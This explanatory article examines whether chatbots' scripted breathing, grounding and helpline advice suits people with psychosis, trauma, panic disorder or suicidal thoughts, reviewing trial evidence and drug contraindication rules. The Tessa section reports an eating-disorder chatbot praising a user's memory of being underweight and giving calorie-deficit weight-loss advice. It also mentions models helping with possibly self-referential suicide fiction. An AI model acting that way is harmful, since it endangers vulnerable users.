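# When Chatbots Should Not Offer Breathing Exercises, Grounding or Crisis Helplines

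## Scripted wellbeing advice and the meaning of a contraindication

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational AI systems built for any task. They are not medical treatments, but many people turn to them in distress, and they often reply with the same few suggestions. One is slow breathing, which means deliberately breathing at a reduced rate, often about six breaths a minute with a long exhale. Another is sensory grounding, which directs attention to present sights, sounds and touch to interrupt distress. The chatbot may also give a crisis helpline number. Each of these suggestions helps some people but may fail or harm others, including some people with psychosis, dissociation, trauma, panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot usually has no reliable way to find out who is writing.

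OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes the company made to ChatGPT with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It includes an example of how the model should respond to delusional beliefs, in which the reply suggests a breathing exercise, grounding and a crisis helpline. The user has already sent many messages, which OpenAI left out. Now the user writes that a vessel hovered above the house and that planes and jets are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. They beg for help to make it stop.

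The reply opens by thanking the user and acknowledging that they are scared. It then gives a flat denial: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Next, it lists grounding steps "to help calm the panic". It tells the user to name five things they can see, four they can touch and three sounds they can hear, then breathe in for 4 seconds and out for 6, then put both feet firmly on the floor. The counting is a shortened form of the popular "5-4-3-2-1" exercise, which normally goes on to two smells and one taste. The breathing pattern amounts to six breaths a minute. The reply later suggests talking to a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, and mentions that people in the US who feel in crisis can text 988, the national crisis line. It closes by asking which part of the experience is the most frightening.

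### A script and a treatment

Parts of that reply, such as the mention of the aircraft, fit only this user. But the grounding list is a script, because it could be sent unchanged to a student before an exam or a driver after a collision. A script is a ready-made wellbeing response, either an exercise or a referral, that takes much the same form whoever is asking, even when the sentences around it are personal.

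Helpline referral is the easiest script to trace because companies have described how it works. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the US, the Samaritans in the UK and findahelpline.com elsewhere. Anthropic runs a classifier (a small AI model that sorts text) on Claude.ai conversations. If the classifier flags possible suicidal thinking, or a fictional scenario about suicide or self-harm, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained professional or a local helpline.

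OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a later request might signal danger. These notes make the reply depend more on the person. But the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and a note that someone may be in danger doesn't show whether they have panic disorder.

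A psychologist who teaches slow breathing may use nearly the same words as a chatbot, but first asks what a panic attack is like for the patient, what the patient fears will happen, and whether a doctor has looked for a physical cause. If the patient starts gulping air and getting dizzy, or goes silent and stares at the wall, the psychologist can see this and shorten the breaths, have the patient open their eyes, or stop. They also meet again the following week. A treatment protocol specifies in advance whom the exercise is for, how much of it to do, and what to do if it goes badly.

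A text chatbot receives only what the person types, so it gets no information from someone who feels worse halfway through an exercise and closes the app. In OpenAI's example, the questions to the user come after the exercises, although the omitted messages may have included earlier questions.

Scripts can still be useful. A first-aid leaflet is a script, and it is cheap, quick to use and available at any hour. Whether a script is good enough depends on how differently people respond to it.

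### The conditions

The message about the aircraft reads like psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, typically with delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations (perceptions with no outside source). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* cites a broader description from the organisation Psychosis Australia, which also includes changes in feelings and motivation. The user describes what psychiatrists call thought withdrawal, the belief that something is taking one's thoughts away, and thought insertion, the belief that something is planting them. But one message cannot establish a diagnosis. Similar beliefs can also come from stimulant drugs or from mania, a period of abnormally high energy with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep.

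Dissociation disrupts a person's normal sense of self, surroundings, memory or body. People often describe it as feeling unreal or watching themselves from outside. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow a terrifying or violent event, and involves intrusive memories or flashbacks, avoidance of reminders and a lasting sense of threat.

People with panic disorder have repeated, unexpected panic attacks, which are sudden surges of fear with symptoms such as a pounding heart and breathlessness. They also keep worrying about the next attack or change their lives to avoid it. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) combines obsessions (recurring, unwanted thoughts, images or urges) with compulsions (acts or mental rituals that a person feels driven to perform in response).

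These conditions overlap and can look alike. Some people with PTSD dissociate, and feeling unreal is also a common symptom of a panic attack. Someone who says "I feel unreal and I can't breathe" could be having a panic attack or a flashback, could have smoked too much cannabis, or could have asthma.

### What medicine means by a contraindication

A contraindication is a feature of a person or situation that makes an intervention inadvisable. US regulations require prescription drug labels to include a section on contraindications. For newer drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) reserves that section for situations in which the risk of use "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit". The typical case is a patient whose age, sex, disease or other treatment creates a substantial risk of harm that no potential benefit would make acceptable. The manufacturer must list "known hazards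 and not theoretical possibilities", so allergy does not belong on the list if nobody has demonstrated a severe allergy to the drug. If there are no known contraindications, the section must read "None".

The test is much the same for older drugs, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* adds the situation of continuing a drug despite an unacceptably hazardous reaction. This bears on chatbots because some contraindications appear only after a person has begun, and are noticed only if someone is watching.

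Concerns that do not amount to a contraindication go elsewhere on a drug's label. A serious hazard gets a warning as soon as reasonable evidence links it to the drug, even without proof that the drug is the cause. Precautions cover any special care the prescriber should take. When most of the evidence shows that a drug does not work for a common use, the Food and Drug Administration can require a statement of that in the section on the drug's uses, apart from the hazards. If good evidence supports the drug only in some subgroups of patients, the same section must describe the limits of the evidence.

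For wellbeing exercises, the counterpart to that last requirement is the validated population, meaning the kind of people in whom researchers have tested an intervention and found that it helps. Being outside that population is not in itself a contraindication, because it means only that nobody has tested the exercise in similar people or that nobody has found a benefit, and either is a weaker finding than a known hazard.

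Clinicians also call a contraindication absolute if it rules the intervention out, and relative if it calls for caution or adaptation. The rules for older drugs apply a similar distinction when human data show that a drug can harm a fetus. If a pregnant woman might still need the drug, say for a life-threatening illness that safer drugs cannot treat, the hazard goes under warnings. If the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit, for example because safer treatments are available, it goes under contraindications. The decision therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the size of the hazard. An exercise that makes a few people more anxious is easier to justify if there is nothing else to offer than if an ordinary, attentive question would do as much good.

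One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that the labeling rules cover prescription drugs and don't require anyone to compile a label for a breathing exercise. A manufacturer that writes "None" under contraindications has had to run trials and collect reports of bad reactions, whereas an exercise with no listed contraindications may be one that nobody has checked. Not every clinician's worry about a script is a contraindication, but a lack of recorded harm doesn't prove that the script is safe.

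### Harm, no effect, delay and annoyance

Complaints about scripted advice tend to confuse four different problems. An intervention harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, and the unwanted change is called an adverse effect. It has no effect if they end up the same. It delays better help if the exercise is harmless in itself but the person goes without something more effective while they do it. It is merely unwelcome if they dislike getting it and nothing further comes of that. Identifying harm or lack of effect requires a comparison with no intervention, while identifying delay requires a comparison with the best available alternative. To identify annoyance, asking the person is enough. These problems are harder to separate in practice, as a few invented cases show.

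A 60-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest is tight and his arm is numb, and that he is probably having a panic attack. Slow breathing will not damage his heart, but if he is having a heart attack, delaying an ambulance by ten minutes to do the exercise could kill him. His symptoms are effectively an absolute contraindication to suggesting the exercise instead of an ambulance, but not to breathing slowly while he waits for one.

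Relaxation-induced anxiety is a rise in anxiety brought on by attempts to relax. For example, a woman slows her breathing as instructed and finds her heart racing. Feeling worse for a while does not by itself make something an adverse effect. Exposure therapy, an established treatment for phobias and OCD, deliberately raises anxiety by having patients face what they fear. But in exposure therapy, the therapist has planned for the rise and the patient has agreed to it. The woman expected to feel calmer, so she may conclude that something is badly wrong with her.

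A breathing exercise can also harm someone who finds it helpful. A man with panic disorder might do the exercise in every attack and find that the attack always passes. He becomes convinced that he would have fainted without it, so he never learns that attacks pass anyway. Psychologists call this a safety behaviour, meaning something a person does to prevent a feared outcome, and it can keep the fear going. If the exercise works on him in this way, it is harming him, but he would rate it highly, and a chatbot company that relied on users' ratings would count him as a success.

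Another user says that she called the helpline last night, that it did not help, and that she does not want the number again. The chatbot gives it to her anyway. This is a minor failing if she is annoyed but keeps talking, but if she decides that there is no point in telling anyone and stops writing, she loses a chance of help because of it.

A novelist drafting a scene about a suicide may see a crisis banner, because Anthropic's classifier flags such fiction by design. If the novelist is well, this is a false positive, meaning that the system has flagged someone who is not at risk, and it causes only a moment's irritation. But Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that recent models remain willing to help with creative writing even when details suggest that the story may be about the user's own suicide. Switching the banner off for fiction would remove it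 for those users too, and it could be the most useful thing they see.

The person who fears the aircraft might fall under any of the four headings, and we cannot tell which from the wording of the reply. We need evidence from people who have had psychosis to judge whether calming exercises and flat statements about reality are suitable for it at all.

### How many people are involved

In the same October 2025 document, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The shares of messages were smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thinking or intent, including implicit signs. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to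 Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) put the numbers at roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer total of more than 900 million weekly users, but no new rates. At the old rates, that would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

These numbers are rough counts of signs in text, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Because the conversations are so rare, the company had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. People who hide their symptoms lower the count. Some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so adding the two groups would count them twice.

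Far more people use chatbots for ordinary emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Almost half of users with severe psychological distress had done so. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 27% of AI users, based on reports that ranged from 3% to 70%.

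Much of that spread probably comes from definitions. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which 0.21% concerned mental health when researchers counted only real people seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they counted any mental health content. Percentages of users also differ from percentages of conversations, because someone who asks for coping advice once may have many other conversations about recipes or computer code that year.

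OpenAI's October estimates cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They include no rate for panic disorder, OCD, PTSD or dissociation. Someone having a panic attack seems as likely as anyone to get a breathing exercise, but would be counted only if the conversation also showed signs of a problem the estimates cover.

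## The people in whom these exercises were tested

A finding that an exercise helps applies to people like those in the trial, to the version they used and to the outcome the researchers measured. If students with low mood become less depressed after two weeks with a self-help program, that is good evidence for offering the program to other students with low mood, but much weaker evidence for offering it to people with psychosis or for offering anyone a version that a company has since rewritten.

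Even for the people tested, the main result is an average. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a relaxation exercise lowers anxiety by 2 points in 90% of users and raises it by 5 points in the other 10%. Anxiety then falls by an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 points. The researchers would correctly report that the exercise works on average, but an exercise that lowered everyone's anxiety by 1.3 points would produce the same average.

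The average also depends on who takes part. If the researchers had screened out the sensitive 10%, they would have found a gain of 2 points and no sign of harm. If a company then gave the exercise to a group in which 30% were sensitive, the average change would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.1 points, a slight loss.

Sensitive people are hard to identify. Anxiety rises and falls for many reasons, so a participant who gets worse might have got worse anyway. Researchers have to compare sensitive people who did the exercise with sensitive people who didn't, which means guessing beforehand what makes someone sensitive and recording it. A trial of 200 people would have about ten sensitive people in each arm, and a difference between two groups of ten is hard to tell from chance. Researchers can instead check many traits until one shows a difference, but at the usual statistical threshold, about one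 comparison in twenty looks significant when there is no real difference.

### Whom chatbot trials admit

Woebot, an early mental health chatbot, taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. They gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and directed the other 36 to an ebook about depression. The Woebot group ended up less depressed than the ebook group by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Nearly a third of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group.

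Participants only had to be adults who could read English. The paper lists no exclusion for psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and Woebot automatically gave helpline numbers to anyone who mentioned suicidality, self-harm or long-standing depression. Fitzpatrick and colleagues called the sample "nonclinical", although 46% scored in the moderately severe or severe range for depression. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety and mood, so even though people with psychosis could take part, nobody can tell whether any of the 34 Woebot users had ever had it.

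Later Woebot studies were stricter. *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*, which had no control group, excluded anyone who reported ever being diagnosed with a psychotic disorder or bipolar disorder. It also excluded people who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent to act, or who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. People with suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent could still take part. Because the screening relied on what people reported, someone with undiagnosed psychosis could also have taken part.

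The plan for a trial in teenagers, *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, has a much longer list of exclusions: autism, intellectual disability and recent substance abuse, as well as psychotic and bipolar disorders and serious suicide risk. Participants must have only a routine level of need, and a family member must be available to discuss safety planning if suicidal thoughts arise. A teenager who opens a general-purpose chatbot has had none of these checks and may have no relative who knows about the problem.

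Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, is closer to today's systems because it uses generative AI, which writes new replies instead of choosing from prewritten ones. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They placed each person in one of three groups: major depression, generalized anxiety disorder (persistent, hard-to-control worry), or a high risk of an eating disorder. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to Therabot or a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did in all three groups.

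The trial had no group for psychosis, panic disorder, OCD or PTSD. The third group is easy to misdescribe. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) refers to them as people diagnosed with an eating disorder, whereas Heinz and colleagues describe them as people at high risk of one.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, pooled ten studies with 1,301 people and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. The results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the benefit probably depends on the chatbot, the users or the comparison.

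For anxiety, the same meta-analysis found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations across eight studies with 1,161 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reports that an older meta-analysis of 32 trials found a benefit of 0.29 for both depression and generalized anxiety, but 13 of those trials had a high risk of bias. The disagreement matters because scripted breathing and grounding are mostly meant for anxiety.

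Most of the evidence on generative chatbots comes from people without a diagnosed condition. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* covers 14 trials with 6,314 people. Of its 19 comparisons, 14 used non-clinical samples, and only 7 of the 44 measured effects included a later follow-up. Chatbot trials also tend to test whole programs. Woebot's users got mood tracking, lessons and daily check-ins over two weeks, so their improvement is not evidence that a grounding exercise, such as naming five things they can see and four they can touch, would help on its own.

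Researchers have good reasons to exclude people at high risk. Someone close to suicide might get worse during a trial, and the researchers would be responsible for noticing. But an exclusion is a precaution and doesn't show how the exercises affect the people left out. If trials have excluded people with psychosis, it is unknown whether the exercises help them as much as everyone else, have no effect or harm them. Researchers can also include people at high risk, as they did when testing online coping skills in suicidal outpatients.

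### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa shows what can happen when a chatbot is used with people outside the group in which it was shown to work. Clinical researchers built it to prevent eating disorders, basing it on an online program that had worked better with a human moderator. Moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach large numbers of women, so the researchers tried a chatbot.

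*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes eight scripted conversations on topics such as the ideal of thinness, exercise and bingeing. The intended users were women aged 18 to 30 who worried a lot about their weight and shape but did not have an eating disorder. The team excluded women whose screening answers suggested that they already had one, and told them how to find treatment. The screening questionnaire detects about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, in which people make themselves vomit or misuse laxatives without bingeing.

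*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) then tested the scripted version in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk and found modest benefits. Concerns about weight and shape fell by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group at both three and six months. The chatbot group also had roughly twice the odds of staying free of an eating disorder. Changes in depression and anxiety were no greater than in the waiting-list group.

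Tessa needed supervision even though every line was written in advance. During development, 2,409 people used it, and only 210 of them had completed the screening survey. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that they could recognise such a moment. Chan and colleagues read the transcripts at least once a month and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. They found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments.

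MDedge reported that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded the work, agreed to put the chatbot on its website. In spring 2023, NEDA promoted Tessa as a resource for people struggling with eating disorders, whom the developers had tried to screen out. It was also closing its helpline, which, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate and that people had confused them.

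Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company operating Tessa, had also changed the software in 2022 by adding a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that the charity would not have approved it.

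Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources on healthy eating. When she asked for more, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating at most 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell pointed out that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder, though a doctor might give the same advice to an overweight patient. She sent NEDA screenshots, and it took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on 30 May 2023.

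Generative AI can't be blamed for everything, since a prewritten script can also become unsafe when someone edits it. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, had reported that Tessa was telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Rauws said that this message came from the prewritten part. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, said that her team had not written it.

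The screenshots show what Tessa wrote, but nobody measured how many readers started restricting food because of it, so the size of the harm is unknown. The trial was no longer reliable evidence for the product, because NEDA was offering Tessa to people with a different condition and for a different purpose, and Cass had changed how the chatbot produced its answers. Researchers can test a chatbot in people who already have an eating disorder. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a scripted chatbot among people waiting for treatment.

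### Single-session debriefing after trauma

Long before chatbots, psychologists routinely gave nearly everyone who had been through trauma single-session debriefing, in which a professional asks someone to go over a recent traumatic event in detail and express the feelings it caused. This seemed sensible because talking about a bad experience often helps and early help might prevent PTSD.

*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues, 2003) tested psychological debriefing on 106 patients admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. The researchers randomly assigned them to an hour of debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident, or to no intervention. Three years later they reassessed 61 of the patients, 30 from the debriefing group and 31 controls.

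On average, the two groups did not differ significantly in intrusive memories and avoidance, the main post-traumatic symptoms in the study. But among the patients with the worst symptoms at the start, those who had received debriefing still had symptoms three years later, while those who had not received it had recovered. Debriefing made no difference for patients with milder initial symptoms.

That result comes from about 17 people, eight of whom had the debriefing. Those eight had more severe injuries than the other nine, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in outcomes became statistically borderline in some analyses. But the whole debriefed group also reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and worse everyday functioning, so the evidence against debriefing does not come only from this subgroup.

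*Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* reports a second trial with a similar pattern. It compared two kinds of debriefing with none in 236 trauma survivors and found no overall difference in PTSD symptoms. But among people who were very jumpy and on edge at the start, those given emotional debriefing had more symptoms at six weeks than those given none.

The most alarming figures come from *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, in which 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of the controls. But the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress from the start, and both predicted a poorer outcome, so some of the gap would probably have appeared without debriefing.

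Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a review of 15 trials of mostly poor quality, found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevents PTSD or reduces distress. It concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop, and suggested screening people and treating those who need it. A later meta-analysis limited to work-related trauma, *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, was slightly more positive. Four of its controlled studies found a significant benefit and one found significant harm, but together they showed no consistent benefit.

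One possible explanation is that most people recover from trauma without treatment, and going over the event too early may interfere with that recovery. Mayou and colleagues also suggest that the session may have led patients to keep dwelling on the accident. Neither explanation has been shown to be right, but both describe ways a kind, reasonable-sounding response could make someone worse.

### Mindfulness lessons for whole schools

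The MYRIAD trial (My Resilience in Adolescence) tested mindfulness training, which is closer to the exercises that chatbots suggest. Mindfulness means paying attention to present thoughts, feelings and sensations with curiosity and kindness. The trial, reported in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned UK secondary schools either to teach ten mindfulness lessons or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. The analysis covered 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, most of them aged 11 to 13 at the start. After a year, the groups' risk of depression differed by 0.005 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

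With so many pupils, the researchers could look for groups who did better or worse. *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) sorted the pupils into low-risk and high-risk groups by their initial mental health and by personal and school characteristics. High-risk pupils who had the mindfulness lessons scored 1.47 points worse on a depression questionnaire a year later than high-risk pupils who did not. They also scored slightly worse on well-being. The researchers concluded that the lessons "may be contraindicated" for pupils with existing or emerging mental health symptoms. They suggested that a light program might make such pupils more aware of upsetting thoughts without giving them enough help to cope.

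That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. Depression scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the gap was roughly 0.15 standard deviations, which Montero-Marin and colleagues called too small to matter clinically. They also ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and they acknowledged getting no more significant results than chance would produce. By the standard for drug labels, this is closer to a theoretical possibility than a known hazard.

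The follow-up at about two years makes lasting harm to pupils as a whole less likely. In *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that a few small negative effects from the first year had disappeared. In the larger of the trial's two cohorts, pupils who had taken the lessons reported slightly better well-being, although the pandemic had cut follow-up in that cohort to 42%. These comparisons pooled all pupils, so they do not show what happened to the high-risk group.

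Critics object that psychologists' lists of potentially harmful therapies often rest on thin evidence, and the objection has some merit in both of these cases. Jones and colleagues cite a scoping review in which about 9% of school trials of CBT and mindfulness reported at least one negative outcome, usually in particular subgroups. They also warn against generalising too far from the limited evidence of harm, and cite Bonell, Rose-Clarke and Moore's 2026 critique of calls to abandon such programs.

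The more an intervention helps people, the stronger the evidence of harm we should need before stopping it. Debriefing had no reliable benefit, so even weak evidence of harm was a good reason to stop making it compulsory. If slow breathing helps most anxious people who try it, withholding it from everyone because of a similarly weak subgroup result would do more harm than good.

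## Slow breathing and relaxation

On average, breathing exercises modestly reduce stress and anxiety. But the best-controlled trial found that slow breathing worked no better than breathing at an ordinary pace, which is a problem for the usual explanation that the benefit depends on breathing slowly.

### What slow breathing does to the body

Adults at rest usually take 12 to 20 breaths a minute. According to *Neurophysiological mechanisms of breathing-based well-being practices*, a breathing exercise can change this rate, the volume of each breath, the ratio of inhaling to exhaling, and how long the person holds their breath. The exercise in OpenAI's example, breathing in for 4 seconds and out for 6, slows the rate and lengthens the exhale but has no breath-holds.

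The heart speeds up a little with each in-breath and slows down with each out-breath, largely because the vagus nerve slows the heart less during the in-breath and more during the out-breath. The nerve is part of the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the body down for rest and digestion. At about six breaths a minute, these changes in heart rate become much larger. The reflex that steadies blood pressure has a natural rhythm of about ten seconds, so ten-second breaths amplify it, much as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher.

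Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. Fincham, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of breathwork on stress and mental health*, note that low variability is common in people with stress, anxiety and depression. They also note that about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve carry signals from the body to the brain, so a change in breathing could plausibly affect mood. But slow breathing raises heart-rate variability whether or not the person feels calmer, so a higher reading during the exercise does not show that it is relieving anxiety.

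Slow breathing may also calm people by occupying their attention. *A Perspective on the Similarities and Differences Between Mindfulness and Relaxation* (Luberto, Hall and colleagues, 2020) describes the "relaxation response", a shift towards parasympathetic activity that the physician Herbert Benson identified in the 1970s. People typically bring it about by sitting quietly, keeping their attention on one thing, such as a repeated word or a count, and letting other thoughts go. Someone counting to four and then to six has less attention left for whatever was frightening them. They may also feel more in control, because breathing is one of the few bodily processes that people can take over at will. If attention and control account for most of the benefit, counting breaths at an ordinary pace should help about as much as slowing them.

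### Why deep breaths can make people dizzy

"Take some deep breaths" is riskier advice than "breathe slowly", because the amount of air a person moves depends on the size of each breath as well as the rate. Suppose an adult takes 15 breaths a minute of 0.5 litres each. About 0.15 litres of each breath reaches only the windpipe and other airways, where the blood cannot take up oxygen or release carbon dioxide. The rest of the lungs therefore receives 15 × (0.5 − 0.15), or 5.25 litres of fresh air a minute.

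At six breaths a minute, the same person needs breaths of about 1 litre to get the same amount. If they take deep breaths of 1.5 litres, they get 6 × (1.5 − 0.15), or 8.1 litres a minute, about 54% more than before. The body still produces carbon dioxide at the old rate, so the extra air removes it faster than the body replaces it. If the person kept this up, the carbon dioxide pressure in their lungs would fall from a typical 40 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) to about 26. Researchers often treat anything below 30 as hyperventilation, or over-breathing.

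Low carbon dioxide makes the blood more alkaline and narrows the blood vessels that supply the brain. The person may feel dizzy, their fingers may tingle, and their heart may speed up. They may feel short of oxygen, although they aren't, and breathe even more deeply. Normally the brainstem would correct this by making them breathe less, but following a count partly overrides it.

*Training of paced breathing at 0.1 Hz improves CO2 homeostasis and relaxation* (Szulczewski, 2019) measured carbon dioxide levels in 16 healthy people aged 19 to 29 with no previous breathing training. They breathed in for 4 seconds and out for 6, as in OpenAI's example, for ten minutes a day over a week. Nobody told them how deeply to breathe. On the first day, carbon dioxide fell below 30 mmHg in six of the 16. By the seventh day, only one person was below 30, and that person had been below it before starting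 the exercise.

Their feelings changed more slowly. After the first session, participants were less energetic but no less tense. Tension fell significantly only in the sessions measured on the fourth and seventh days, when people also found the exercise more pleasant. Symptoms such as dizziness and tingling were mild, averaging less than 1 on a scale from 0 to 6, but did not weaken significantly over the week. One participant's carbon dioxide dropped almost as far on the last day as on the first.

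The study had 16 participants and no control group, so it can't show how common over-breathing is. Ten minutes is also much longer than the few breaths a chatbot may suggest. But people who get the exercise from a chatbot may be trying it for the first time, and Szulczewski's participants over-breathed most and got no relief from tension on their first try. In earlier research that Szulczewski cites, participants stopped over-breathing within three days when researchers monitored their carbon dioxide and told them to take shallower breaths whenever the level fell too far. A chatbot can't measure carbon dioxide, but it can suggest breathing "slowly and gently" instead of "deeply".

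### Trials of slow breathing

A meta-analysis by Fincham and colleagues combined randomised trials that compared breathing exercises with something other than a breathing exercise. Across 12 trials with 785 adults, the breathing groups ended up 0.35 standard deviations less stressed than the control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a breathing group was less stressed than about 64% of the control group. The benefit was 0.32 standard deviations for anxiety (20 trials) and 0.40 for depression (18 trials).

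The 12 stress trials had a mean age of about 42, and three-quarters of the participants were women. Six trials recruited people with physical health problems, five recruited people without a clinical condition, and only one recruited people because of their mental health. That trial found a benefit of 0.26, but the margin of error ran from a clear harm to a large benefit, so it provides little evidence about people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

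The trials also had weaknesses that could exaggerate the benefit. Three had a high risk of bias, and the other nine raised some concerns. In seven, the control group had no comparable activity, so people in the breathing group may have improved partly because they expected to or because someone was paying attention to them. Fincham and colleagues found no lasting bad effects directly attributed to the exercises, but only six of the 26 trials in the whole meta-analysis actively reported on harm.

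*Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health*, a 2025 review, makes the evidence sound broader than this. It describes two subsequent meta-analyses covering 38 studies on anxiety and depression, but these appear to be the 20 anxiety trials and 18 depression trials from the same 2023 paper, many of which measured both. The review also notes that regular practice seems to matter more than long sessions, which supports teaching breathing exercises through an app or a course more than suggesting them once in the middle of a crisis.

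The trial by Yilmaz Balban, Neri and colleagues (2023), in *Brief structured respiration practices enhance mood and reduce physiological arousal*, is closer to what a chatbot offers, because people followed short recorded instructions at home. Most of the 108 participants came from an undergraduate psychology class at Stanford University. The researchers excluded anyone who reported psychosis, suicidality, bipolar disorder or a substance use disorder serious enough for the study to make it worse. For five minutes a day over 28 days, 24 people did mindfulness meditation and 84 did one of three breathing exercises:

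- **Cyclic sighing:** a deep breath in, a second short one on top of it, then a long, slow breath out.
- **Box breathing:** equal periods of inhaling, holding, exhaling and holding again.
- **Cyclic hyperventilation:** 30 deep breaths followed by a 15-second hold with empty lungs, three times over.

Positive mood, on a scale from 10 to 50, rose by an average of 1.9 points after a breathing session and 1.2 after meditation. The difference was statistically significant in a model that also accounted for how many days people had practised. Anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.0 points after breathing and 4.0 after meditation, but this difference was not significant. People's general tendency to be anxious did not change in any group. In the debriefing survey, 10% reported negative experiences with the exercises.

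This trial is best known for the claim that cyclic sighing works best, but Yilmaz Balban and colleagues acknowledged that their groups were too small to compare the breathing exercises with one another. Cyclic sighing was the only exercise that beat meditation on positive mood in the statistical model, yet the average gains from the three exercises were nearly identical, at 1.89, 1.84 and 1.97 points. The trial also gives little support to the heart-rate explanation, since neither resting heart rate nor heart-rate variability changed significantly over the month. The wristbands measured both during sleep, so they could have missed short-lived changes during the exercises.

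According to *Dissecting Cardiovascular Responses to a Fixed‐Interval Volitional Sighing Protocol*, a study from January 2026, the sharp breath in during a sigh abruptly speeds up the heart and raises blood pressure, and relief comes afterwards. Someone already frightened by a pounding heart might notice it speeding up and stop before the relief comes.

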